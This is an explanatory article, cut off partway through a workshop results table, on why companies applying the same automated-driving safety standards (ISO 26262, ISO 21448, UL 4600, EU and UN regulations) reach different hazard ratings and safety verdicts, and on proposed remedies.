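# Why companies reach different safety verdicts under the same autonomous vehicle standards, and how to reduce the variation

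## How a safety standard becomes a company's safety verdict

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task while it is active, with or without a person ready to take over. Before putting an ADS on public roads, a company must decide that it is safe enough, and international standards and regulations guide that decision. Most of these documents specify which analyses to carry out and which arguments to make, but the company chooses the hazards, risk ratings, targets and evidence. Two competent companies can therefore follow the same text and reach different verdicts on similar vehicles.

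Two hypothetical companies, Alder and Birch, have each built a driverless shuttle with an emergency stop button and a top speed of 25 km/h, but no steering wheel, pedals or safety driver. The shuttles are much like the pod that Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues described to twelve safety engineers in *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment* (2017). Both companies apply ISO 26262, the main standard on failures in vehicle electronics, and both rate the same event, in which the shuttle drives into a pedestrian. Alder's engineers reason that a collision at 25 km/h can kill, that the shuttle encounters pedestrians on almost every trip, and that nobody on board can take over. They rate the event ASIL D, the strictest of the standard's four Automotive Safety Integrity Levels. Birch's engineers agree about how often the shuttle encounters pedestrians.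 But their shuttle slows down near crowds, so they expect serious injuries rather than deaths, and they think most people would get out of its way. They rate the event ASIL B, two levels lower.

Neither team has broken a rule, and the gap between their ratings is realistic. Expert groups in Khastgir and colleagues' workshop rated this same event anywhere from ASIL C down to QM ("quality management"), which means no special safety level is needed.

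### The chain of judgements

The rating is only one step toward a verdict, and the work starts with a description of the system. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (Schildbach, 2018) explains that, under ISO 26262, engineers write down what the vehicle should do, where its limits lie and what it connects to, leaving the specific hardware and software for later. For an ADS, the description includes the operational design domain (ODD), which is the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions the company designed the system for. The company sets the ODD itself, even under the binding EU rule for driverless vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022). Alder might include rain and dusk in its ODD, while Birch includes only dry daylight.

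Next the engineers list hazards, which are potential sources of harm, and combine each one with a driving situation to get a hazardous event. Schildbach names brainstorming, failure mode analysis, quality records and field studies as typical ways to find hazards. None of these guarantees a complete list. The engineers then rate every event. ISO 26262 calls the listing and rating together the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). The company sets a safety goal for each event and derives technical requirements from the goals. Each requirement takes on the highest ASIL among the goals it serves, so a rating that a few people agreed on in a meeting can determine how other people test a brake controller.

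The company also needs an acceptance criterion, the highest level of remaining risk it will accept. Under the EU regulation, the manufacturer defines this too, taking into account accident data, the performance of competently and carefully driven vehicles, and the state of the art. The company then gathers evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads, and uses it to support a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Finally, the company's own safety board, an outside assessor or a public authority judges the safety case.

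These steps depend on each other. Birch's decision to run only in dry daylight removes some events from its hazard list, and it changes how often the others occur, which human drivers make a fair comparison, and which tests are worth running. One early choice can therefore lead two companies to different verdicts, and the person who reads the safety case may never examine that choice. Differences can also cancel out, since a company that rates a hazard leniently may ask for more evidence later. Comparing the verdicts alone therefore can't show where the companies' decisions differed.

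### The main documents and their legal force

Three of the most important documents are voluntary. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which concerns harm caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns harm from a system that works as designed but is not good enough for the situation, such as a camera that cannot handle low sun. UL 4600 covers the safety case for an autonomous vehicle as a whole, and includes damage to property and the environment as well as injury. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, class all three as industry consensus standards and note that UL 4600 makes the creator of the safety case responsible for defining "safe".

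The fourth, ISO/TS 5083, gives guidance on achieving and demonstrating the safety of an ADS, from design to the period after release. It applies to level 3 and level 4 systems, according to the scope text published by BSI, the British standards body. Both kinds of system drive the vehicle within their ODD, but only level 3 systems need a person who can take over on request.

Schildbach notes that ISO 26262, though voluntary and not itself law in the United States or the EU, can matter in a product liability case. In Germany, for example, a manufacturer may escape liability by proving that the state of technology at delivery gave it no way to avoid or notice a defect, and ISO 26262 is regarded as a more or less complete record of that state. There were few or no known precedents when he wrote.

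The other three documents are regulations. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, and the European Commission's 2022 text records the intention to make it compulsory in the EU. Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, which is binding in every member state, covers the ADS of fully automated vehicles in three uses: carrying people or goods within a predefined area, carrying them on a fixed route between hubs, and automated valet parking. The EU has so far allowed these vehicles onto the market under a small-series scheme limited to 1,500 registrations per type per year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added technical requirements for valet parking as the first step towards lifting that limit.

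UN Regulation 185 will cover automated driving systems more generally, but it is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified states of the draft on 30 July 2026, and the draft fails if more than one-fifth of them object within six months. The regulation therefore cannot bind anyone before late January 2027, although *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reported in June that the wait would be roughly one month.

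### Type approval and self-certification

Who makes the final safety decision depends on the country. The EU uses type approval, which means an authority must approve a vehicle type before the manufacturer can sell it. The authority, or a technical service that tests and audits on its behalf, would assess Alder's shuttle against the regulation and could refuse it.

The United States relies on self-certification. The *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026) from NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, explains that the agency does not certify vehicles. The manufacturer declares that its vehicle meets all applicable federal safety standards, and must use "reasonable care" in doing so. Koopman and Widen observe that those standards mostly concern conventional vehicle features and have little to do with how an automated driving system (ADS) drives. A company's judgement that its software drives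 safely enough may therefore face no federal check until NHTSA finds a defect, often through a pattern of crashes.

The UN forum that wrote Regulation 185 also prepared a parallel global technical regulation under a separate treaty that includes the United States. This regulation does not bind manufacturers by itself. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), after a favourable vote each state should start the process of bringing some or all of the text into national law, or explain in writing why it cannot.

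### Fixing a process or fixing a test result

According to NHTSA (2020), a US federal standard sets a performance threshold that a vehicle or part must meet. The underlying statute requires the standard to be stated in objective terms. If two laboratories run the same test on the same brake hose and get different results, one of them has probably made a mistake, and a third laboratory can find out which. ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and UL 4600 instead mainly prescribe a process. A company complies by properly analysing its hazards and building its safety argument, and two teams can both do that and still reach very different conclusions.

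Regulations often mix the two approaches. For vehicles with standing or unrestrained passengers, Regulation 2022/1426 limits combined horizontal acceleration to 2.4 m/s² and its rate of change to 5 m/s³, unless traffic rules set other values. It allows exceptions in situations such as emergencies. Anyone with an accelerometer can check Birch's shuttle against those limits. But the same regulation also requires that the shuttle be free of unreasonable safety risks in comparison with similar transport services, and the manufacturer chooses the basis for that comparison. The 2026 rules for valet parking are similarly mixed. They cap the speed at 30 km/h, but the manufacturer specifies the smallest road user that its system can detect, and the approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria for the tests. Having the authority set the criteria takes that judgement away from the company, though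 two authorities could still set them differently.

One reason for writing rules this way is that an ADS faces too many situations for a fixed set of tests to cover. A handful of tests covers most of what a brake hose does, but Schildbach argues that the number of requirements for an automated vehicle grows enormously and may even become infinite. The European Commission says it requires the manufacturer's own safety documentation, in addition to performance requirements and tests, because these systems are complex.

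Standards writers also want to leave room for technology that does not exist yet. A rule requiring a laser scanner would exclude a company that can do the job with cameras, and a motorway lane-change test is no use for a campus shuttle. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir described the new UN rules as technology neutral and "use-case agnostic". *UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026) links this neutrality to support for innovation.

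The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the UN forum that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to session reports reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, similarly contrasts the safety case with a single "bright-line" performance metric. Without such a metric, a regulator comparing Alder's verdict with Birch's has to compare the arguments behind them.

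### Severity, exposure, controllability and the ASIL table

ISO 26262 does offer something that looks like a common scale. Its HARA gives each hazardous event three ratings.

Severity (S) is how bad the harm could be. S0 means no injuries, S1 light or moderate injuries, S2 severe injuries that the victim will probably survive, and S3 injuries that may well be fatal. Exposure (E) is how common the driving situation is. E0 means it is practically unheard of, E1 that it occurs less than once a year for most drivers, E2 a few times a year, E3 once a month or more, and E4 on almost every drive. Controllability (C) is how easily the driver or other people at risk can avoid the harm. C0 means the situation is controllable in general. At C1, at least 99% of people can usually avoid the harm, at C2 at least 90%, and at C3 fewer than 90%.

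The engineers then look up the level in a table, which Khastgir and colleagues reproduce from the 2011 edition:

| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1 | E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2 | E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2 | E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E1 | QM | QM | A |
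| S3 | E2 | QM | A | B |
| S3 | E3 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E4 | B | C | D |

Schildbach's shortcut is to add the three class numbers. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Any event with a lower total or a zero rating is QM. Addition roughly works because the classes are a little like a logarithmic scale. For instance, going from C1 to C2 raises the share of people who may fail to avoid the harm from 1% to 10%.

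Alder rated its pedestrian collision S3, E4 and C3. The sum is 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, which gives ASIL D. Birch also chose E4, but it chose S2 because its shuttle slows down near crowds and C2 because it expects nine out of ten pedestrians to step aside. Its sum is 2 + 4 + 2 = 8, which gives ASIL B. The companies differed by only one class on S and one on C, but for sums from 7 to 10, each one-class change moves the result by a full level. Changes in the same direction add up, so Birch's result was two levels below Alder's.

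Half of the table's 36 combinations come out as QM and only one as ASIL D. Schildbach expects controllability to rise to C3 in general for automated vehicles, since the person on board may be unable to do anything, and only three of the twelve C3 combinations are QM. Birch got its C2 by relying on the pedestrian's reactions instead of a driver's. The definition of controllability permits this because it includes other people at risk.

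A higher ASIL costs more to meet. Schildbach gives a target of at most 10 random hardware failures per billion hours of operation for ASIL D, and 100 for ASIL B. In software unit testing, ISO 26262 highly recommends deliberate fault injection at ASIL D but only recommends it at the lower levels. Khastgir and colleagues write that the industry is always driven towards lower ASILs to keep development costs down, and that this bias can itself make ratings inconsistent. It could affect Birch's engineers even if they aren't cynical, because when two classes are both defensible, the cheaper one can easily seem more convincing.

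### Reliability and validity

Whether assessments agree is a separate question from whether they are correct. Reliability is the extent to which repeated or independent assessments give the same result. The Society for Risk Analysis (2015) defines validity as the degree to which an assessment describes the concepts it sets out to describe. If a regulator ordered every company to rate shuttle collisions S2, Alder and Birch would agree on severity, but they might both be wrong. Khastgir and colleagues cite a review of quantitative risk analysis in which different expert teams obtained significantly different results. The reviewers argued that a compulsory method could make the results converge without making them accurate.

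Aven and Heide (2009), in *Reliability and validity of risk analysis*, add that the meanings of "reliability" and "validity" depend on what the analyst thinks a risk figure represents. If a probability estimates a real frequency, two analysts who give different figures cannot both be right. But if it expresses an analyst's own uncertainty, analysts who know different things may reasonably give different figures.

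They also distinguish three kinds of reproducibility, whose definitions Khastgir and colleagues quote. The narrowest is whether a method gives the same result on a rerun, as when Alder's team rates its shuttle again a month later. A harder test is whether different teams agree when they use the same method and data. The hardest is whether different teams agree when they share only the scope and objectives of the analysis and can choose their own method and data.

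Disagreement between companies is mostly of this last kind. Alder and Birch have their own crash data, simulators and rating guides, and neither sees the other's. Their scopes also differ, because each company defined its own ODD. Some of the difference between their verdicts may therefore be justified. For example, if Birch's shuttle slows down near crowds, a lower severity rating could be correct.

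Khastgir and colleagues' workshop held much more constant, giving every group the same pod, the same two events and the same ASIL table. This is closer to a test of different teams using the same method and data, although the researchers apply their results to cases where teams choose both freely. Real companies have more choices to make and probably differ more widely than those groups did. To measure by how much, a researcher would need companies to assess the same vehicle in the same ODD, so that differences between vehicles are not mistaken for differences in judgement.

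## What counts as a hazard, and in which situations

A company that doesn't list a hazardous event won't rate it, set a safety goal for it or test for it. Alder's and Birch's lists of hazards and driving situations differ before either company has rated anything, and this can lead to different verdicts. The lists differ partly because "hazard" can mean different things.

### Two definitions of a hazard

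ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 both define a hazard as a potential source of harm, but they specify different causes. In ISO 26262, the cause must be malfunctioning behaviour of the "item", the system or function the company is analysing. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the part of the standard that contains the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), excludes the nominal performance of electronic systems from its scope. ISO 21448 covers hazards that can arise without a malfunction, so its definition gives the cause as "hazardous behavior at the vehicle level".

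In *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) traced how the terms in ISO 21448 depend on each other and found that neither standard defines "hazardous behaviour". Readers cannot work out the meaning from related terms either, because the definitions are circular. The diagrams in ISO 21448 show hazardous behaviour as the result of a triggering condition, such as low sun, activating a weakness in the system, but the definitions of the weakness and the triggering condition both refer back to hazardous behaviour. Because SOTIF is the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards of this kind, the researchers conclude that the standard's central objective is not clearly defined.

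"Hazardous event" is ambiguous too. ISO 21448 defines an event as an occurrence at a point in time, but ISO 26262 defines a hazardous event as a hazard combined with an operational situation, without limiting it to a point in time. Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues (2017) encountered this problem when they analysed a driverless roadworks vehicle in *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle*. They decided that ISO 26262 must mean a period of time, and wrote "hazardous scenario" instead.

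Companies can also place the hazard at different points in the chain of causes. Putze and colleagues describe an ADS following a truck with sheets of ice on its roof. The ADS cannot see the ice well, so it keeps its normal distance. They call the unadjusted distance the hazard, and the hazardous event begins when the ice starts to fall. They avoid calling the collision a hazard because emergency braking can no longer help by then, although the examples in ISO 21448 include collisions. A HARA guide in the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International instead defines a hazard as a "precrash scenario involving human exposure to harm", which makes the driving situation part of the hazard. An authority that received one list of each kind could not compare them line by line, even if both companies had identified the same dangers.

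Both ISO standards also count only injury to people as harm. If Birch's shuttle scrapes a parked car at walking pace and nobody could have been hurt, the event doesn't belong in either analysis, though it would count under UL 4600.

Putze and colleagues propose a small change to ISO 21448. The standard would adopt the general definition of a hazard, a potential source of harm from any cause, and define hazardous behaviour as behaviour that can lead to a hazard. Every term would then be defined by reference to harm, so the definitions would no longer be circular. Engineers would still have to judge whether a particular delay or swerve "can lead to" a hazard. The definitions may still change, because ISO has marked the HARA part of ISO 26262 for revision and has drafted a new vocabulary part, for which the comment period on a working draft closed on 3 March 2026.

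### One late reaction to a cyclist

Suppose both shuttles are driving at 25 km/h and brake one second late for a cyclist crossing their path. Each travels about seven metres in that second. Where the event goes in the paperwork depends on why the shuttle braked late.

If an overheated processor dropped camera images, the cause is a malfunction and the event belongs under ISO 26262. If the processor worked but the detection software is poor at recognising cargo bikes, the cause is a performance insufficiency and the event belongs under ISO 21448. ISO 21448 also applies if the software correctly follows a rule to wait for several detections before braking, but the rule makes the shuttle brake too late.

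The second case is hard to classify because a malfunction is a departure from what the designers intended, so the answer depends on what they wrote down. If Alder's specification requires the software to detect every cyclist within 0.3 seconds, Alder's engineers can treat a slower detection as a malfunction. The same delay looks like a SOTIF problem at Birch if Birch never set a time limit. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, note that insufficiencies in components fall under both standards, although they consider the coverage of AI components in ISO 26262 inadequate.

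Under ISO 26262, engineers rate the late reaction for severity, exposure and controllability, then assign it an ASIL. ISO 21448 has no ASILs. In its first risk evaluation, as Putze and colleagues describe it, engineers check only whether severity and controllability are above zero, and leave out exposure. If both are above zero, the company must set an acceptance criterion and later show that it meets it. Alder could therefore end up with strict development rules for its detection software, while Birch ends up with a target for test driving.

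Either company could also leave the event off its list of hazards. Czarnecki and Kuwajima point out that missing an obstacle in a single camera image is usually harmless, because the vehicle can brake a little harder afterwards, but missing it in image after image can cause a crash. A team that examines errors one image at a time could therefore conclude that a missed cyclist is not hazardous. Czarnecki and Kuwajima propose that the team instead describe a pattern over time, such as the total time for which the software loses the obstacle during the approach, which also catches many short gaps that add up.

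*Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment beyond ISO 26262* (2018) recommends a single HARA for functional safety, SOTIF and other safety concerns. Engineers then don't have to decide which standard covers an event involving the cyclist, and two teams are less likely to each leave it to the other. A single HARA will still miss the event if the engineers don't think of it.

### System boundary, ODD and method of analysis

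Stolte and colleagues analysed a vehicle that protects road workers on German motorways. It follows a works truck along the hard shoulder at no more than 12 km/h, with nobody on board. To keep the analysis manageable, the team defined the system as the automation logic alone and treated the brakes, steering, drivetrain and sensors as connected elements, which can inherit safety requirements from the logic. The logic can also access the brakes and steering when a person drives the vehicle to the site, at up to 90 km/h, so the team included manual driving. They found that unintended steering on that journey was an ASIL D event, which an analysis of the driverless mode alone would have missed.

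A boundary can also cause teams to miss combinations of failures. *SAHARA* (Kemmann, 2015), a doctoral thesis on automotive hazard analysis, gives the example of a power supply failure that causes the loss of power steering, headlights and engine torque at once. If one team analyses steering and another analyses lighting, neither may list the loss of both. A car with 100 services, each with one way to fail, has 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰, which is too many to list by hand. Kemmann found that analysing only single failures produced insufficient safety goals, and developed software that covers the combinations while asking engineers to assess only a few of them.

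Changing the ODD changes the hazard list as well. The roadworks vehicle was originally meant to steer into the right-hand lane to get around obstacles. The project dropped this manoeuvre because it was too difficult for the available resources, which removed the associated hazardous events from the list. The vehicle's low speed also affected the remaining ratings. Failure to detect a person or vehicle on the hard shoulder was rated QM because people can generally avoid such a slow vehicle. Restricting the ODD is a legitimate way to make a vehicle safer, so a short hazard list can result from either a limited ODD or a careless analysis.

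A narrower ODD can also make some events more common. Putze and colleagues observe that an ADS restricted to traffic jams is more likely to have a truck in front of it. Birch also cannot ignore dusk, even though its ODD covers only daylight, because its shuttle might fail to stop in time when the light fades. Guidance from the University of York includes operation outside the ODD among the causes of dangerous behaviour that engineers should analyse.

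The York guidance also notes that ISO 26262 gives only limited help with how to look for hazards, so companies choose their own methods. Three common ones start from different places:

- In a guide-word analysis, often called HAZOP, engineers take each function and combine it with words such as "no", "more", "less" or "late". "Brake for obstacle" plus "late" gives the cyclist event directly.
- In a failure analysis, such as failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they take each part or function, ask how it could fail, and follow the effects. This finds the overheated processor easily, but not a detection system that works as designed and is simply too slow.
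- In systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), they start from accidents, draw the control loops, and ask which commands would be unsafe in which circumstances. This can reveal a planner that holds off braking because it wrongly expects the cyclist to stop, with every part in working order.

Abdulkhaleq, Wagner and colleagues (2017), in *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture*, applied STPA to a fully automated vehicle project at the supplier Continental. They identified 24 accidents, 176 hazards, 27 unsafe control actions and 129 unsafe scenarios. STPA defines a hazard more broadly than ISO 26262 does, as a system state or set of conditions that leads to an accident in a worst-case environment. One of the hazards is that the vehicle "receives wrong environmental model data". ISO 26262, as Kemmann quotes it, requires hazards to be observable at the level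 of the whole vehicle, and a bystander cannot observe wrong data. Many of the 176 hazards may therefore be causes that another method would record elsewhere, so the total doesn't show how many dangers that method would have missed.

Even when companies use the same method, small differences in how they word a function can change what they count as a hazard. NHTSA's *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (2018) includes guide-word tables for 24 functions of a system that keeps a car in its lane. For the function that switches the system off at the driver's request, the tables list "intermittently deactivates" as not hazardous. For the function that switches it off when the driver stops paying attention, they list the same malfunction as a possible cause of lane departure. The difference makes sense because an inattentive driver may not notice that the system has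 switched off. A company that defined a single "deactivate" function would assess this malfunction only once, and might judge it not hazardous.

The differences may shrink when companies turn hazards into safety goals. NHTSA (2018) used guide words, failure analysis and STPA on this one system and derived only five vehicle-level safety goals. Many different malfunctions lead to the same few goals, so two companies with very different hazard lists could still agree on what the vehicle must never do. However, the study combined the methods rather than assigning each to a separate team, so it can't show how often that would happen.

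### How splitting a situation lowers the ASIL

Once a company has identified a hazard, it must decide in how much detail to describe the situations in which the hazard could hurt someone. That choice can change the ASIL by two levels without any change to the vehicle.

Suppose Alder rates a steering failure near cyclists S3 because a cyclist could die, and C3 because fewer than 90% of people could avoid the collision. Under the duration bands in the 2011 edition of ISO 26262, which Kemmann reproduces, a situation is E4 if it takes up more than 10% of operating time, E3 if it takes up 1% to 10%, and E2 if it takes up less than 1%. The shuttle spends 20% of its operating time near cyclists, so this situation is E4. By the sum rule that Schildbach gives, 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, which is ASIL D.

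Now suppose Birch has the same figures but divides the situation by weather, light, road type and traffic into 25 equal slices. Each slice takes up 0.8% of operating time, so each is E2. The sum for every slice is 3 + 2 + 3 = 8, which is ASIL B. The safety goal takes the highest ASIL among its events, so it is also B. The shuttle still spends 20% of its time near cyclists, but the ASIL table has no step that adds the slices back together.

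The 2011 edition of ISO 26262, as Kemmann quotes it, requires companies to ensure that the level of detail in their situation list "does not lead to an inappropriate lowering of the ASIL". Kemmann interprets the rule by asking which details are necessary for the hazard to become an accident. If the steering fails beside a cyclist, the collision can happen in rain or sunshine, so listing them as separate situations is inappropriate. But if the hazard is that the shuttle brakes too weakly for a slippery road, the wet surface contributes to the danger and belongs in the description.

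The word "inappropriate" is hard to apply because some splits that lower a rating are sound engineering. Stolte and colleagues first had a single safety goal, rated ASIL D, to prevent the roadworks vehicle from crossing the line into live traffic. They later separated steering within the specified range from steering beyond it. Within the range, the vehicle drifts into the lane more slowly and other drivers have a better chance of reacting, so that goal fell to ASIL B. A new goal, to keep the steering from exceeding the limit, received ASIL D. The ASIL D requirement thus moved from the sensors and software to a simpler function that limits the steering angle, which may well be easier to build to that standard.

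Other splits are harder to judge. In the same analysis, the parked vehicle can start to roll from the hard shoulder into the right-hand lane. The team wrote one row for a convoy of trucks and another for ordinary cars. In the convoy, the truck in front hides the vehicle from the truck behind, but the contact is only slight, so the ratings are S2, E4 and C2. In the other row, a car hits the vehicle at high relative speed, but the car's driver can easily see the vehicle coming, so the ratings are S3, E4 and C1. Both sets of ratings add up to 8, which is ASIL B. If the team had written a single row for "traffic in the right-hand lane" and taken the worse rating each time, it would have had S3, E4 and C2, which is ASIL C. The two-row version is more realistic, and nothing suggests that the team was looking for a lower rating, but another competent team could have written one row.

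An assessor who suspects over-splitting can group the rows that share the same hazard, severity and controllability, and add up their operating time. If the total falls into a higher exposure class, the company should be able to give a physical reason for keeping the rows separate. In the roadworks example, the total stays in the same class because both rows already had an exposure of E4.

### Budgeting incidents instead of listing situations

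*The Quantitative Risk Norm* (Warg, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) argues that, for an ADS, the problem is more fundamental than the level of detail. The paper, written by a team that included engineers from companies developing automated driving, gives four reasons why the ISO 26262 HARA does not suit such a system.

Unless the ODD is very limited, the number of relevant situations is practically infinite, so nobody can show that a list of them is complete. Every decision the ADS makes also influences its exposure to these situations, so engineers can't just look exposure up. For example, if Birch's shuttle takes quiet streets, it encounters fewer cyclists.

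Their third reason is that engineers can't identify hazards without considering how the ADS drives. Suppose a fault limits a car's braking to 4 m/s² on dry asphalt. This is a hazard for a human driver, who expects the car to stop faster. An ADS that detects the fault can slow down and keep a larger gap. And if its designers set it to avoid braking above 3 m/s² for comfort, it will rarely need more than 4 m/s² anyway.

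Finally, a HARA assigns one fixed frequency to conditions that vary by place and season, such as snow or pedestrians running into the road. This may make the design more cautious than necessary. An ADS could use current local information instead.

The first reason is weaker for simple vehicles. Warg and colleagues accept that a conventional analysis may be feasible for the roadworks vehicle, which drives slowly in one lane. But Stolte and colleagues needed several rounds even for that vehicle, and warned that analysts who rely only on expert knowledge could miss scenarios. The point about exposure applies to Alder's and Birch's shuttles no matter how small their ODDs are.

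The alternative is a quantitative risk norm, which starts from the harm and works backwards:

1. The company defines consequence classes, such as light injuries, moderate injuries and deaths, and sets a maximum frequency for each. It can add classes for lesser incidents, such as bodywork damage or frightening a pedestrian.
2. It sorts every possible incident into types that do not overlap and leave nothing out, for example by who collides with whom and at what speed.
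3. It estimates what share of each incident type ends in each consequence class.
4. It gives each incident type a frequency budget, so that the contributions to every consequence class add up to less than the limit.
5. Each budget becomes a safety goal, such as keeping collisions with pedestrians and cyclists below 10 km/h to less than a stated frequency.

For every consequence class j, Σₖ p(j,k) · f(k) < F(j) must hold, where f(k) is the budget for incident type k, p(j,k) is the share of type k incidents that end in class j, and F(j) is the limit for that class.

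The following invented figures show how Alder might budget for collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, per million operating hours, if slower and faster collisions were the only two incident types. The slower collisions are split into 70% light and 30% moderate injuries, as in Warg and colleagues' own made-up example. The assumed split for the faster ones is 30% light injuries, 60% moderate injuries and 10% deaths.

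| Incident type | Budget | Light injuries | Moderate injuries | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision below 10 km/h | 10 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Collision at 10 to 25 km/h | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| Total | | 7.24 | 3.48 | 0.08 |
| Limit | | 10 | 4 | 0.1 |

All three totals are within their limits. If new crash data showed that 20% of the faster collisions were fatal, deaths would rise to 0.16 and exceed the limit. Alder would then have to cut the budget for faster collisions from 0.8 to below 0.5 and design a shuttle that could meet the lower budget.

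This method removes two of the problems described above. Splitting an incident type no longer makes the limits easier to meet, because collisions in daylight and at dusk count toward the same limits. The company also no longer needs to decide whether the late reaction to the cyclist was a malfunction or an insufficiency, because incidents count toward the same limits whatever their cause.

Warg and colleagues leave the number of classes to the company, and they deliberately set no limits because how safe is safe enough was still an open question. Alder and Birch could also estimate different injury shares from different crash data. The scheme fits some incidents poorly, such as a crash the ADS provokes between two other vehicles. The totals can also hide unfairness. Warg and colleagues note that a low overall death rate would hardly be acceptable if the budget assigned all of the deaths to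 collisions with children.

Engineers return to the situations later, when they have to show that the design will stay within its budgets. Warg and colleagues think the situations belong at this stage because which ones matter depends on the design. The budgets also make it easier to compare two companies, because disagreements take the form of numbers. If Alder allows 0.1 deaths per million hours and Birch allows 0.3, anyone can see the difference. Warg and colleagues concede that stating such figures may be controversial, but point out that the existing integrity levels already imply tolerated frequencies without making them explicit.

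### Shared catalogues and reused analyses

A less radical remedy is to give every company the same list of situations. The German automotive industry association, VDA (2023), sells a catalogue of driving situations with exposure (E) ratings for use in an ISO 26262 HARA. If Alder and Birch look up the same entry, they get the same E. Experts set the ratings from various data sources, considering how long and how often each situation occurs.

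The catalogue standardises the wording of situations and their exposure, but not hazards, severity or controllability. VDA does not claim the catalogue is complete. Its ratings focus on cars and exclude special vehicles such as taxis, which may be the closest conventional equivalent of a driverless shuttle. A catalogue also can't account for an ADS that chooses its own routes, an objection that Warg and colleagues and Putze and colleagues both raise to fixed exposure values. Companies also still pick the entries, so one may choose a broad situation while another combines several narrow ones.

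Kemmann describes further limits of such lists. An entry that mentions ice may mean that the air is cold or that the road is slippery, and the reader cannot tell which. Manufacturers and suppliers agree on shared ratings in laborious meetings. If they added every new situation, the list would become too long to use, so in practice engineers pick an entry that is close to the real situation but not quite right.

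Kemmann proposes an ontology, a formal vocabulary of the factors that make up a situation and the relations between them. Engineers build a situation from features of the vehicle, its surroundings and its interactions, and the software finds similar situations that someone has already rated. It can also detect certain contradictions, such as rating "driving on a wet motorway" as more common than "driving on a motorway". Kemmann reports more consistent exposure ratings and efficient reuse. He leaves severity and controllability to experts in medicine and human behaviour. The consistency check would also accept Birch's 25 slices, because each slice is rarer than the whole.

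Software can generate situations as well as store them. Stolte and colleagues describe a method from their project that produces an extensive list of combinations of operating modes, functions, malfunctions and scene features. This makes people less likely to overlook a combination, but someone still has to judge by hand how dangerous each one is.

Publishing complete analyses would let companies compare their reasoning as well as their vocabulary. Stolte and colleagues explain that companies normally keep HARAs confidential. They published theirs in full, with a reason for almost every rating, so outsiders can check it. For example, they estimated that obstacles appear on the hard shoulder about once a week, but rated the exposure E2, which by frequency means a few times a year. They chose the lower rating because a vehicle rarely stops in the gap between the protective vehicle and the truck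 it follows. A critic could argue for E3, but with S2 and C1 the result would still be QM. The analysis gives other teams a worked example to challenge, but a single analysis standardises very little, and few of its ratings would carry over from a slow vehicle without passengers to a passenger shuttle.

The most recent proposal is for companies to reuse their own hazard analyses. Somasundaram and Vijayakumar (2026), in *Unique Methodology to Cluster and Reuse the "Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment"*, warn that analysing the same function in several separate HARAs may lead to inconsistent ratings or even conflicting safety goals, but they do not measure how often this happens. Their example is power steering, where engineers have for years analysed electric, electrically pumped hydraulic and motor-assisted hydraulic systems separately, although the functions are identical. They would group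 such functions into one "cluster HARA", and anyone developing a new system with the same function would adopt its existing safety goals.

This standardises the goals for each function, regardless of the technology behind it. The ratings may not fit every vehicle, though, because sudden braking is more dangerous for standing passengers in a shuttle than for belted passengers in a car, even if the braking function is the same. For versions of one system, *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development according to ISO 26262* (2020) proposes the more cautious rule of rating every version and letting the one with the highest ASIL represent the group. Reuse also spreads mistakes. If the first team underrates a steering failure, every later project inherits the error, so their ratings agree but are wrong. If Alder and Birch each built their own clusters, both would become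 more consistent internally, but nothing would bring the two companies' ratings closer together.

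## Rating the risk of the same hazard

Even if Alder and Birch listed the same hazardous events in the same words, they would still have to rate each event's severity (S), exposure (E) and controllability (C). Khastgir and colleagues ran a workshop to test how much experienced engineers differ in these ratings, and whether written rules reduce the differences.

### Twelve engineers, two events, four rounds

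The twelve participants came from North America and Europe, and all had experience with functional safety assessments. Eight were specialists who had taken part in international committee discussions on ISO 26262. The other four applied functional safety principles in their development work. Nine worked for suppliers, two for vehicle manufacturers and one in research.

Khastgir and colleagues divided the participants into three groups of four and asked each group to agree on ratings for two hazardous events: the driverless pod travelling into a pedestrian or cyclist, and the pod braking when it shouldn't. The groups rated both events in each of four 25-minute rounds. Participants moved between groups after the first and third rounds, while each group's moderator stayed, so the groups had the same members in rounds 2 and 3.

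Before round 3, the researchers gave participants written rules for severity and controllability. They asked participants not to question whether the rules were valid, but participants were free to interpret them. The researchers wrote no rules for exposure because they expected every group to choose E4, the highest class.

| Round | Written rules | Pod travels into pedestrian or cyclist | Pod brakes unintentionally |
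|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | A, B, C | QM, A, B |
| 2 | No | QM, C, C | QM, A, A |
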